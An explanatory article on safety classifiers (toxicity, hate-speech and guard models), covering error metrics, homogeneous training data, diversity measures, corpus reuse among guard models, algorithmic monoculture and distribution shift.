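# Homogeneous training data in safety classifiers and how well they generalise across platforms and populations

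## What safety classifiers are and how their errors are counted

A safety classifier is a model that scores text for harm so that a system or a person can block, remove or review it. Social networks use these classifiers on posts, news sites on reader comments, and AI companies on chatbot prompts and responses. What counts as harm depends on the operator, and may include hate speech, threats, sexual content, instructions for making a weapon, or rudeness.

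Safety classifiers often learn from examples that come from a few platforms, are mostly in English and were labelled by a small pool of people. Such a classifier can do well on text that resembles its training data but badly on text from another platform or another group of speakers. Researchers have measured these failures many times but still disagree about the cause.

### From a post to a decision

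When a reader comments on a news article, the site may send the text to a classifier, which returns a score between 0 and 1, or a separate score for each category of harm. The site's operators choose a threshold, say 0.8, and a rule for what happens to comments that score above it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial services, describes the usual arrangements. A blog with no staff may delete everything above the threshold. A bigger site may show every score to a human moderator as advice, or send moderators only the posts that score close to the threshold. Platforms also have milder sanctions than deletion, such as age barriers, warning labels, or no longer recommending the post.

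Large platforms divide the work in a similar way. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one AI model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system decides whether to delete it, demote it or pass it to a review team. The reviewers' decisions then become more training data.

An operator can change the threshold without changing the model. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta's filters would require "much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). With the same model, a higher threshold means that fewer harmless posts are removed by mistake and more harmful ones are left up. A report that a classifier "misses" hate speech is therefore ambiguous, because the model may have given the post a low score or the operator may have set the threshold too high.

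### How a classifier learns

*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) divides building a classifier into four steps. Developers collect posts, annotators label them according to written guidelines, software turns the text into numbers, and a model learns to predict the labels from those numbers. In the last step, a training program compares the model's output with the annotators' label, adjusts the model's weights slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this over thousands of examples. Because no one gives the model a concept of hate, it learns whatever patterns go along with the label, including patterns that do so only in that dataset.

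Developers keep back part of the labelled data as a test set. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), for example, trained a model on a collection of 24,783 tweets, using 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. A split like this keeps the test tweets out of the training data, but they still come from the same platform, collection method and labelling project as the training tweets, which makes the test fairly easy.

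### Three kinds of classifier

Toxicity and hate-speech classifiers come from research on online abuse. A typical one is a fairly small language model, such as Google's BERT, that researchers have trained further on tens of thousands of labelled posts. The two kinds of classifier detect different things. Garg and colleagues use a common definition of toxicity: rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Röttger and colleagues define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. Under these definitions, calling a stranger an idiot is toxic but not hateful.

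Commercial moderation services offer paid or free access to a classifier over the internet. The customer sends text and receives scores, but usually learns little about the model or its training data. The best-known service is Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, according to a figure cited by Hartmann and colleagues, and academics adopted it as a standard measure of toxicity. Its last day will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google's cloud division run the other four services in the audit.

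Guard models are safety classifiers built on a language model, mainly to check prompts to AI systems and the systems' replies. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, argued that older moderation tools were poorly suited to this job because they enforced one fixed policy and did not distinguish between a user asking for something and an assistant supplying it. They built their model on Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, and labelled 13,997 prompts and replies to train and test it. Its input contains the conversation, a written list of forbidden categories, and an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant. Its output begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word is used as the score. An operator can rewrite the list of categories without retraining the model, but needs to test how well the model follows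 the new list.

Later guard models have more training data and a wider scope. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes 1.19 million training examples and a third label, "controversial", for text on which reasonable policies differ. *UniGuard* (2026) compares several guard models, including some that inspect the steps an AI agent takes with its tools. The boundary between guard models and social media moderation is also fading as Meta and other companies move toward using language models for moderation. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) starts from this shift.

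### Counting errors

Errors are counted the same way for all three kinds of classifier. Suppose annotators have labelled 1,000 posts and judged 100 of them harmful, and a classifier then scores every post. The counts below are invented.

| Score | Harmful posts | Harmless posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 15 | 160 |
| below 0.2 | 5 | 700 |
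| Total | 100 | 900 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags the top two rows, which contain 80 harmful posts and 40 harmless ones. *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. *Recall* is the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100. The 20 it misses are false negatives, which leave the people they target under-protected. The *false positive rate* measures over-flagging as the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags, here 40 out of 900, or 4.4%.

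*F1* combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.73 in this example. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. Accuracy, the share of all posts judged correctly, is 94%, only four percentage points higher than if the classifier had never flagged anything.

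Many papers report *macro F1*, which averages the F1 for the harmful class with the F1 for the harmless class. In the example, this raises the score from 0.73 to 0.85 because harmless posts are plentiful and easy to classify. *GLiGuard* (2026) calls macro-averaged F1 the standard protocol for guard models. Readers comparing F1 scores across papers need to know which version each paper used.

Every figure so far depends on the threshold:

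| Threshold | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 83% | 50% | 1.1% | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 80% | 4.4% | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 32% | 95% | 22.2% | 0.48 |

Two other measures apply to the ranking as a whole. *AUC* is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The harmful post scores higher in 84,450 of them, with two posts in the same row counted as half, so the AUC is 0.94, compared with 0.5 for random scoring.

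*Average precision* also works down the ranking, averaging the precision at each step, weighted by the recall gained there. Here it is 0.50 × 0.83 + 0.30 × 0.67 + 0.15 × 0.32 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.67. A random ranking would get about 0.10, the share of harmful posts in the data.

The same classifier scores 0.94 on one measure and 0.67 on the other because precision, and with it average precision, depends on how common harm is. Garg and colleagues put harmful content at no more than 3% of tweets. If 30 of the 1,000 posts were harmful instead of 100, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, the classifier would flag 24 harmful posts and about 43 harmless ones. Precision would drop from 67% to 36%, while AUC would not change.

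AUC also doesn't measure whether the threshold is well chosen. Hartmann and colleagues measured a respectable AUC of 0.83 for Perspective on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of mostly implicit hate speech. But at the threshold used in the audit, Perspective missed 75% of the toxic texts while flagging only 1.2% of the harmless ones.

The Qwen3Guard results show how much a guard model's setting can affect its score. An operator can run it in strict mode, which counts "controversial" text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which counts it as safe. On one English benchmark of prompts, the largest version has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On another, it has 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The reported average of 90.0 over seven benchmarks uses the better mode for each one. With either mode fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 that the *Qwen3Guard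 Technical Report* gives for a rival, PolyGuard. An operator moderating unfamiliar text has no labels to show which mode works better, so the lower figure seems more realistic to me.

### What an average can hide

Speakers of a minority dialect might have written 100 of the 1,000 invented posts, including 10 harmful ones. If the classifier catches 4 of those 10 and flags 18 of the other 90, its recall for this group is 40% and its false positive rate is 20%, compared with 84% and 2.7% for everyone else. Because the group is so small, overall accuracy is still 94% and the totals in the first table don't change.

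Real systems show gaps of this sort, and larger ones. Google's cloud service had a false positive rate of 39% on ToxiGen as a whole. Hartmann and colleagues tested it on 200 toxic and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, and it flagged 385 of the 400. Even if it caught every toxic text, it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones, yet recall alone would have made it look excellent for this group. The auditors warn that some of ToxiGen's labels are doubtful, but it would take an implausible number of bad labels to explain so many false positives.

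Reporting only false positives is the opposite mistake. A classifier that can barely process a language may give nearly all text in it a low score, and so flag almost no posts, harmless or harmful. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages and found that the language a system processes worst can look the most fairly treated when false positives are the only measure. They also point out that reducing one type of error can increase the other. Raising the threshold to reduce wrongful removals of posts in a dialect also gives its speakers less protection against abuse.

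### Functional tests

Even separate figures for each group do not show which sentences a classifier got wrong, or why. To find out, researchers borrowed functional testing from software engineering. A functional test gives a program inputs chosen to probe a single ability and checks the output, without examining the program's internal workings. HateCheck applies this method to hate speech in English. Its 3,728 cases average about nine words each and form 29 tests. Eighteen cover ways of expressing hate, such as threats, slurs, or spellings altered to evade a filter. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which differs by one word from "I hate immigrants". One test checks whether a model can distinguish a slur used in attack from the same word reclaimed by the people it once insulted, as in "We fought hard for queer rights."

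Röttger and colleagues chose the abilities after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. They wrote the cases by hand, many as templates with a slot for a group's name, and used the same sentences for seven groups. Five annotators checked each case, and Röttger's team discarded any on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label. The remaining cases are clear-cut, which limits what the test covers. It leaves out humour, for instance, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. Failing on a nine-word sentence that nearly everyone reads the same way is a serious error, but passing shows little beyond the absence of one particular weakness. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten more languages, but omits the reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

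For the first tests with HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues trained two BERT models, each on a different Twitter dataset. Each model reached a macro F1 of about 70 on its own test set, but they correctly classified only 36% and 49% of HateCheck's harmless cases. Both did worst on negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", where they correctly classified about one case in eight. They also misclassified most of the reclaimed slurs. One model correctly classified 35% of the template cases about women, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other six groups, although the cases differed only in the name of the group.

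Commercial services show a similar drop when the test data changes. In its documentation, Jigsaw reports AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective on held-out data. Hartmann and colleagues also measured 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw published, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the three datasets from other sources.

A classifier that works on its own test set may fail elsewhere for several reasons. The training text may have lacked the kind of speech found in the new setting, or the annotators may have misread it. The operator may have kept a threshold that suited the old data. Or the network may be unable to represent the distinction, in which case more varied examples would not help. Röttger and colleagues name both gaps in the data and limits of the architecture as possible causes of the failures they found, and they acknowledge that black-box tests offer only indirect evidence about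 which is responsible.

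## What it means for training data to be homogeneous

Perspective scored much better on Civil Comments than on datasets from other sources. Readers posted the comments in Civil Comments through a commenting system for news sites, and Jigsaw ran a public competition on about two million of them. A model trained on these comments has many examples to learn from, but nearly all were written by people who comment under news articles.

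Training data is homogeneous when its text or labels are drawn from few sources, topics, authors, language varieties, annotators or generators. How few is too few depends on the text the classifier will be used on, so there is no fixed threshold. For example, ten thousand posts from a cycling forum are a reasonable basis for moderating that forum but not a dating app.

### The dimensions

Training data can come from a single platform, as Civil Comments does. It can also be narrow in topic, often because of how researchers collected it. Harmful posts are rare, so dataset builders tend to search for slurs or hashtags, and they mostly find abuse that contains those words. Data can also come from too few authors. If a few prolific accounts wrote most of the hateful posts, a model may learn those accounts' writing habits. A dataset can be narrow in target group, as when one built to study misogyny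 may contain almost no antisemitism. It can also be narrow in language or dialect.

Labels can be homogeneous even when the text is varied. *Like trainer, like bot* (2017) examined whether different norms of offence would produce different classifiers. It used 100,000 Wikipedia comments that people had already scored for toxicity, and built separate classifiers from the scores of demographically distinct groups of annotators.

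The newest dimension of homogeneity is the model that generated the data. When a language model writes the training examples, the phrasings and scenarios it produces most often recur throughout. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 generated 85% of the training examples in WildGuardMix, a widely used corpus for guard models.

A corpus needs a separate verdict on each dimension. "Diverse" with no dimension attached says very little.

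### Neighbouring problems

A small dataset can be more varied than a large one. A thousand posts from fifty forums cover more platforms than two million from one commenting system. Adding text from the same source helps when a dataset is too small, but not when it is too homogeneous.

Class imbalance is a lopsided ratio of harmful to harmless examples. Even when that ratio is balanced, the harmful examples can be mostly of one kind. Inan and colleagues' Llama Guard dataset had a nearly even split of 7,228 safe prompts and 6,769 unsafe ones, but 3,915 of the unsafe prompts were about planning crimes and only 89 were about suicide and self-harm.

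Label noise means scattered mistakes in the labels, whereas annotators with similar backgrounds may misread the same posts in the same way, so that their agreement looks like quality. Mazza and Levi (2026) treat noise and lack of variety as separate faults in *BARRED*, a system that generates training data for custom guard models. When they dropped the step that verifies labels, accuracy on a human-curated test fell from 85% to 58%. In another experiment, accuracy rose as the generator drew on more variations of the task, quickly at first and then more slowly.

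Model collapse, in the strict sense, is the degradation that occurs when each generation of models trains on the output of the one before, so that rare content gradually disappears. Mazza and Levi use the term more loosely, for synthetic datasets that lack the full variety of a task. Data can be homogeneous without repeated training on model output, for example when someone downloads two million comments from one platform.

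### Three hard cases

A corpus from one platform is homogeneous by platform, whatever its size. It may still vary in topic and author, and it may be all a developer needs to train a model that moderates the same kind of comment section. Problems arise when an operator uses that model on a different kind of platform, such as a gaming chat.

A corpus is harder to judge when it contains every group but in the wrong proportions. Suppose four groups each write a quarter of a site's posts but make up 70, 10, 10 and 10% of the training data. This is a representation gap, a mismatch between a group's share of the training data and its share of the text the classifier moderates. No group is absent, so the corpus is only partly homogenised, and the damage probably depends on absolute numbers as well as shares. Ten per cent of two million comments is 200,000, which may well be enough to learn a dialect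 from, while ten per cent of 1,000 comments is only 100.

The third case is translated English safety data. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) assembled 1.91 million training examples in 17 languages for *PolyGuard*, 1.47 million of them by machine-translating WildGuardMix, an English dataset. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports 86,759 items in the training portion of WildGuardMix. Seventeen times that is about 1.47 million, so this part of PolyGuard's corpus appears to hold about 87,000 distinct items, each in 17 versions.

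That part is divided almost perfectly evenly among languages, but its topics, scenarios and generating models are exactly as varied as those of the English original. The labels are no more varied either, because Kumar's team labelled the English items and copied the labels to the translations. Human raters checked 50 items per language and gave the translations an average score of 81 out of 100. The majority safety labels for the English text and its translation almost always matched (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

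The translations mostly kept their meaning, but translating a corpus only adds languages. It can't add a slur or a scam that exists only in Thailand, because there is no English original to translate. Kumar and colleagues also added about 430,000 examples from real multilingual chats. The most common harms in these chats were sex crimes and sexual content, whereas in WildGuardMix they were non-violent crime and hate. Adding the chats made the models more robust across different kinds of test data.

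### Measuring variety

The simplest measures count words. *Distinct-n* is the number of different n-word sequences (n-grams) in a corpus divided by the total number of those sequences. The posts "You are an idiot" and "What a stupid man" make much the same insult, but their eight words are all different, so together they have a distinct-1 of 1, the maximum. *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticises n-gram measures for overlooking meaning and style. The ratio also falls as a corpus grows, because common words recur, which makes datasets of different sizes hard to compare.

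Other measures use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts are close together. *Mean pairwise distance* is the average distance between pairs of texts in the corpus. It can be high for a corpus with only two topics if those topics are far apart. It also depends on the embedding model, which may handle a dialect badly.

*Fill distance* requires a sample of the text that the classifier will meet in use. For each text in the sample, an analyst finds the nearest training example, and the fill distance is the largest of these gaps:

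fill distance = max over target texts x of (min over training texts t of d(x, t))

A high value means that at least one target text is unlike anything in the training data. The measure's weakness is that a single outlier can determine the value. Once a target text has one close neighbour in the training data, adding more does not change the value.

The *effective number of groups* in a corpus is exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each group's share. For shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10%, it is about 2.6, which means the corpus is as varied as one with 2.6 groups of equal size. It would be 4 if the four groups were equal and 1 if there were only one group. For Llama Guard's six categories of unsafe prompt, it is about 3.2.

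This calculation needs a group label for every text. Developers usually know the platform or the generating model, but rarely the author's dialect. DCScore, a measure from Zhu and colleagues, needs no group labels. It uses the similarities between texts to calculate the probability of matching each text to itself rather than to another text in the dataset, then adds up these probabilities. The total runs from 1, if all the texts are identical, to the number of texts, if all are distinct. Merging a dataset with an exact copy of itself leaves the score unchanged. If an embedding model gave all translations of a text the same embedding, DCScore would count PolyGuard's seventeen language versions as one, whereas a count of distinct words would include seventeen vocabularies.

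*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) compares a corpus with a reference corpus using two scores. The fidelity score is high when every part of the corpus is close to some part of the reference. The diversity score is lower the more text would have to move, and the farther it would have to move, for the corpus to match the reference's proportions.

The measures can give conflicting results for the same data. In the invented example below, four groups each write a quarter of a site's posts. Texts within a group are identical, and texts from different groups are one unit apart. The columns show three possible training sets, with each group's share in per cent.

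| Measure | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 33, 33, 33, 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective number of groups | 4.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Diversity score of Wang and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Fill distance (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The training set on the right leaves out the fourth group, yet it scores better than the 70, 10, 10, 10 set on three of the four measures. Only fill distance shows that the group is missing, but it is the same for the other two sets. An auditor who wants to detect both missing groups and uneven group sizes needs at least two measures, or just a table of counts.

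None of these numbers reflects the labels. A group may have its proper share of the corpus yet appear only in posts that attack it.

There is some evidence that diversity scores predict accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained models on sets of generated school maths problems, and the models trained on less diverse sets solved fewer test problems. Mazza and Levi found that coverage of the test cases and accuracy rose together for custom guard models. Neither experiment tested hate speech on an unfamiliar platform, so for moderation these scores are more useful for finding gaps in coverage than for predicting accuracy.

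### How guard-model corpora borrow from one another

Training data can also be homogeneous across systems. If all developers use the same corpus, the field as a whole has little variety, even if that corpus is reasonably varied. Guard-model developers often reuse one another's material.

| Corpus | Prompts | Replies | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard | Anthropic's harmlessness data | an internal Llama model | Meta's in-house red team |
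| WildGuardMix (training part) | mostly synthetic; some from Anthropic's data and from two collections of real chats | GPT-4 and a range of other models | mainly GPT-4; OpenAI's moderation service for the real chats |
| Aegis 2.0 | Anthropic's data and three other published sets | Mistral 7B; Gemma 2 for refusals | 12 annotators; a jury of three language models |
| PolyGuard | WildGuardMix in translation; the same two collections of real chats | from the same sources | Llama Guard 3, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, with WildGuardMix's own labels |

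Anthropic published conversations for research on making assistants helpful and harmless, including attempts to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies. Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard's whole dataset on first prompts from these conversations. Rao and colleagues took 9,491 of WildGuardMix's training prompts (11%) from existing human-written safety datasets, including Anthropic's. That selection included subsets used to build the first Aegis corpus. Only 1,888 of WildGuardMix's training prompts, about 2%, came from real chats.

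Borrowed labels are harder to spot than borrowed prompts. Ghosh and colleagues at Nvidia could not use WildGuard to label the replies in Aegis 2.0 because of its licence, so they used a jury of three other models, choosing the models and instructions whose labels correlated best with WildGuard's. WildGuard's judgements, many of which came from GPT-4, therefore influenced Aegis 2.0 even though it contains none of WildGuard's output. PolyGuard also takes its harm categories from Llama Guard 3, one of the models that labelled its data.

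*A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2026) merges WildGuard's data with BeaverTails, ToxicChat and other existing datasets into a corpus with 106 categories and no new human annotation. Merging adds variety, but it cannot add a kind of harm that is missing from all the sources.

A dataset that reuses another's examples can inherit its gaps. Ghosh and colleagues analysed the topics in WildGuardMix and found little about suicide and self-harm or the sexual abuse of children. They were promoting a rival dataset, but Llama Guard had only 89 prompts on suicide and self-harm, which suggests that the shortage on that topic was not unique to WildGuardMix. Translating WildGuardMix reproduces its gaps in every language, and in PolyGuard only the real chats could fill them.

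The table also shows that the datasets are independent in some respects. The Llama Guard and Aegis 2.0 datasets share a source of prompts, but different people labelled the prompts under different policies, so models trained on the two datasets might well disagree about a borderline request.

### Perspective as a common ancestor

Research on toxicity depended even more heavily on a single source, the Perspective API. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. In 29 of them, researchers used it to filter training text for language models, and in 61 they used it to help evaluate language models. Some researchers also trained models on Perspective's scores and then tested them against Perspective, so a model that had copied its errors scored well.

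This dependence also makes results fragile. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite other researchers who re-scored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of test prompts, with a later version of the model. The number of prompts that counted as toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models on a major benchmark changed.

Jigsaw is closing Perspective. It stopped accepting new access requests after February and is not offering direct help with migration. Jigsaw says demand for a standalone tool like this has fallen. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to study those scores after the service closes, but they won't be able to use it to score new text.

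Perspective's training data will stay in use. Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as the most used open alternative, was trained on data from three of Jigsaw's public competitions and so inherits Jigsaw's notion of toxicity. Researchers who switch to OpenAI's free moderation service would again depend on one company, which can change the model without changing its name.

### Algorithmic monoculture

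Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if that algorithm is more accurate than anything each would use alone. For example, if two firms use the same screening software and it misjudges a good applicant, both will reject that person. If they used different, slightly less accurate programs, one firm might hire the applicant the other overlooked.

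Platforms do not compete for posts as firms compete for applicants, so the result does not carry over directly to moderation. The concern there is for speakers, who can normally leave a platform that keeps removing their harmless posts, but moving does not help if every other platform makes the same mistake.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned this concern into something measurable. They call it a systemic failure when every decision-maker fails the same person. Their component-sharing hypothesis holds that systems built from the same data or models will produce more such failures. To test it, they divide the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate to be expected if the systems failed independently:

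homogenisation = share of people whom all systems fail ÷ product of the systems' failure rates

Suppose three platforms each wrongly flag 4% of harmless posts. If their errors were independent, all three would flag 0.04 × 0.04 × 0.04 of these posts, or about 6 in 100,000. If they used identical classifiers and thresholds, all three would flag 4,000 in 100,000, which is 625 times the rate for independent errors. If they shared only some of their errors and jointly flagged 1,000 in 100,000, the rate would be about 156 times as high as for independent errors. Each platform's false positive rate is 4% in all three cases, so auditing one platform alone would not reveal the difference.

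The first experiments used German loan records and US census data. Bommasani and colleagues trained models for two or three different predictions about the same people, such as whether a person had a job and whether they had health insurance. The models either all learned from the same records or each learned from its own records, drawn from the same population. Sharing records generally led to more systemic failures, although average error rates were nearly identical. The gap in systemic failures closed as the training sets grew. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, where the ratio stayed near 1.

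Two companies that each train a moderation classifier on a separate set of a million comments from the same platform may end up with much the same errors. They would probably need data from different sources to get different errors.

Sharing a pretrained model gave mixed results. On photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch on that one dataset shared more failures than models adapted from CLIP, a general image model trained on far more varied data. Bommasani and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that the models trained from scratch all picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's broader training protected against this. If they are right, sharing a broadly trained model can be safer than sharing a narrow dataset, and how narrow the data is matters at least as much as whether something is shared.

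Their language experiment included a hate-speech dataset, but only as one of four unrelated tasks, alongside film reviews and news topics. No post went through more than one moderation system. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) extends the approach to commercial machine learning and is not specific to moderation. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) deals with the theoretical limits on training accurate models that do not fail together.

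For moderation, the effect remains a plausible inference from shared data, and no one seems to have measured it directly. Some evidence points the other way. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and Paes, 2024) found that equally accurate toxicity models can classify the same post differently. Researchers could measure the effect without much difficulty by running one set of harmless posts through several classifiers of known origin, counting the posts that all of them flag, and comparing that count with the number expected if their errors were independent. Perspective's archived scores could stand in for one of the classifiers. To learn whether the same people are wrongly flagged each time, researchers would also need several posts from each author, but many public datasets do not identify authors.

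## Why a classifier trained on narrow data fails on different text

A test score predicts how well a classifier will work in use only if the posts it is used on resemble those it was tested on. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, note that researchers mostly evaluate hate-speech models on the assumption that training, test and future posts all come from the same distribution. This assumption often fails when the training data is narrow, and the right remedy depends on how it fails.

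Let x be the text of a post and y its label, harmful or harmless. P(x, y) is the probability of meeting that text with that label. Distribution shift is any difference between this probability in training and in use:

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found at least six names for dataset shift in the literature and proposed standard definitions for its main kinds.

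### Three kinds of shift

The text can change while the labels keep their meaning:

P_train(x) ≠ P_use(x), with P(y|x) unchanged

Covariate shift occurs when the mix of posts, P(x), changes but the probability that a post with a given text counts as harmful, P(y|x), stays the same. A classifier trained on news comments and used to moderate a gaming chat will encounter abbreviations and insults that were not in its training data, even if a moderator would judge each post the same way in both places. People trying to evade a filter cause the same problem deliberately. Yin and Zubiaga describe misspelt slurs, and ordinary words such as "Skype" and "banana" that hate communities use as code. They cite a 2018 comparison of models in which rare or unknown words appeared in 30% of the false negatives on Wikipedia comments and 43% of those on tweets.

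The meaning of the label can also change while the text stays the same:

P_train(y|x) ≠ P_use(y|x), with P(x) unchanged

Concept shift occurs when the correct label for the same content changes, for example because platforms have different policies. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of dating content, which may be acceptable in a product for adults but not in one for children. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) applies five policies to the same 62 pairs of images. The share of images classed as unsafe ranges from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which forbids even a picture of a couple embracing.

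Research datasets differ in this way too, though the evidence is less direct. Yin and Zubiaga report a comparison of word vectors in which "hate speech" in one Twitter dataset looked very different from "hate speech" in another. The two teams may have defined hate differently, or applied similar definitions to tweets on different topics. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* finds that public benchmarks for guard models follow inconsistent policies, and that they differ more on prompts than on replies.

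Finally, harm can become more or less common:

P_train(y) ≠ P_use(y), with P(x|y) unchanged

Harmful and harmless posts may each look the same on a platform as in the training data, but occur in different proportions. A dataset built by searching for slurs may be 30% harmful, while a platform's ordinary feed is less than 1% harmful. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this prior probability shift. Others call it label shift, a term that is easy to confuse with a change in what the label means.

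Moreno-Torres and colleagues said little about cases in which several of these things change together. They considered such cases rarer than the others and impossible to solve. These cases are probably common in content moderation, because a new platform tends to have its own topics, rules and amount of abuse.

### When only the share of harm changes

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. Its precision depends on π, the share of posts that are harmful:

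precision = 0.80π ÷ (0.80π + 0.05(1 − π))

The table applies this classifier to 10,000 posts from a curated dataset and 10,000 from an ordinary feed. Both are invented.

| | Curated dataset, 30% harmful | Ordinary feed, 0.7% harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful posts | 3,000 | 70 |
| Harmful posts flagged | 2,400 | 56 |
| Harmless posts | 7,000 | 9,930 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 350 | 497 |
| Precision | 87% | 10% |
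| F1 | 0.83 | 0.18 |

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove that a fixed model keeps its recall and false positive rate when only the prevalence of harmful posts changes. The model's output depends only on the text, and the text of harmful posts has the same distribution as before, so the model flags the same share of them. The same is true of harmless posts.

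A fall in precision therefore does not by itself show that narrow training data is to blame. A classifier trained on ideally varied data would also have 10% precision on the ordinary feed if its recall and false positive rate were the same. Keeping precision at 87% on that feed with the same recall would require cutting the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.08%.

The same score also corresponds to a different probability of harm on the ordinary feed. Suppose 80% of posts that scored 0.8 in the curated dataset were harmful, which is odds of 4 to 1. The overall odds of harm are about 61 times lower on the ordinary feed, so the odds for a post with this score fall to about 1 to 15, a probability of about 6%. An operator who keeps the old threshold is therefore relying on the wrong probability.

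Recall and the false positive rate are better evidence about the training data than precision is. If both stay the same between two sets of posts, a difference in prevalence is enough to explain lower precision on one of them. If either gets worse, the text or the labels have changed too.

Measuring them requires labels from the new platform, but Lipton and colleagues show that unlabelled posts can reveal something. If only prevalence has changed, the share of posts that the model flags gives an estimate of the share that are harmful:

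π = (share flagged − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05)

On the ordinary feed the model flags 5.5% of posts, from which the formula correctly estimates a prevalence of 0.7%. If only prevalence changes, the model can flag anywhere between 5% and 80% of posts, so if it flagged only 2%, something else must have changed too. When harm is rare, a small change in the false positive rate can make the estimate badly wrong. If that rate were 5.5% on the new platform rather than 5%, the formula would return 1.4%, twice the true figure.

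A change in prevalence usually comes with other changes in the data. When developers collect a dataset by searching for slurs, many of its harmless posts contain slurs too, and these are harder to classify than posts about everyday topics. The false positive rate could therefore improve on an ordinary feed, and precision would fall less than the table suggests, though it can still fall a long way. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores and found that 38% of them were offensive but not hateful: they used profane or aggressive language without attacking a protected group. Hate was hard to find in that data both because it was rare and because it resembled ordinary rudeness.

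### Shortcut features

A shortcut feature is a surface cue that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose a group's name appears in 200 training posts, 160 of them hateful. A model that flags every post with the name is wrong 40 times. A model that ignored the name and flagged none of these posts would be wrong 160 times, so training favours the shortcut.

On another platform, where members of the group talk to one another, the name appears in 1,000 posts, of which 20 are hateful. The model flags all 1,000 and is wrong about 980 of them. If it flagged none, it would be wrong about only 20.

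The probability that a post with the name is hateful has dropped from 80% to 2% because the mix of sentences containing the name has changed, not the meaning of the label. A person reading whole sentences could easily apply one definition of hate on both platforms, but a model that relies on the name alone cannot detect the change in the sentences around it.

Skewed counts like these can come from the keyword searches that dataset builders use to find harmful posts. Garg and colleagues describe a version of this method that takes its keywords from the toxic posts in an initial random sample. If a group's name is among the keywords, the dataset will contain many attacks on the group and few of its everyday conversations.

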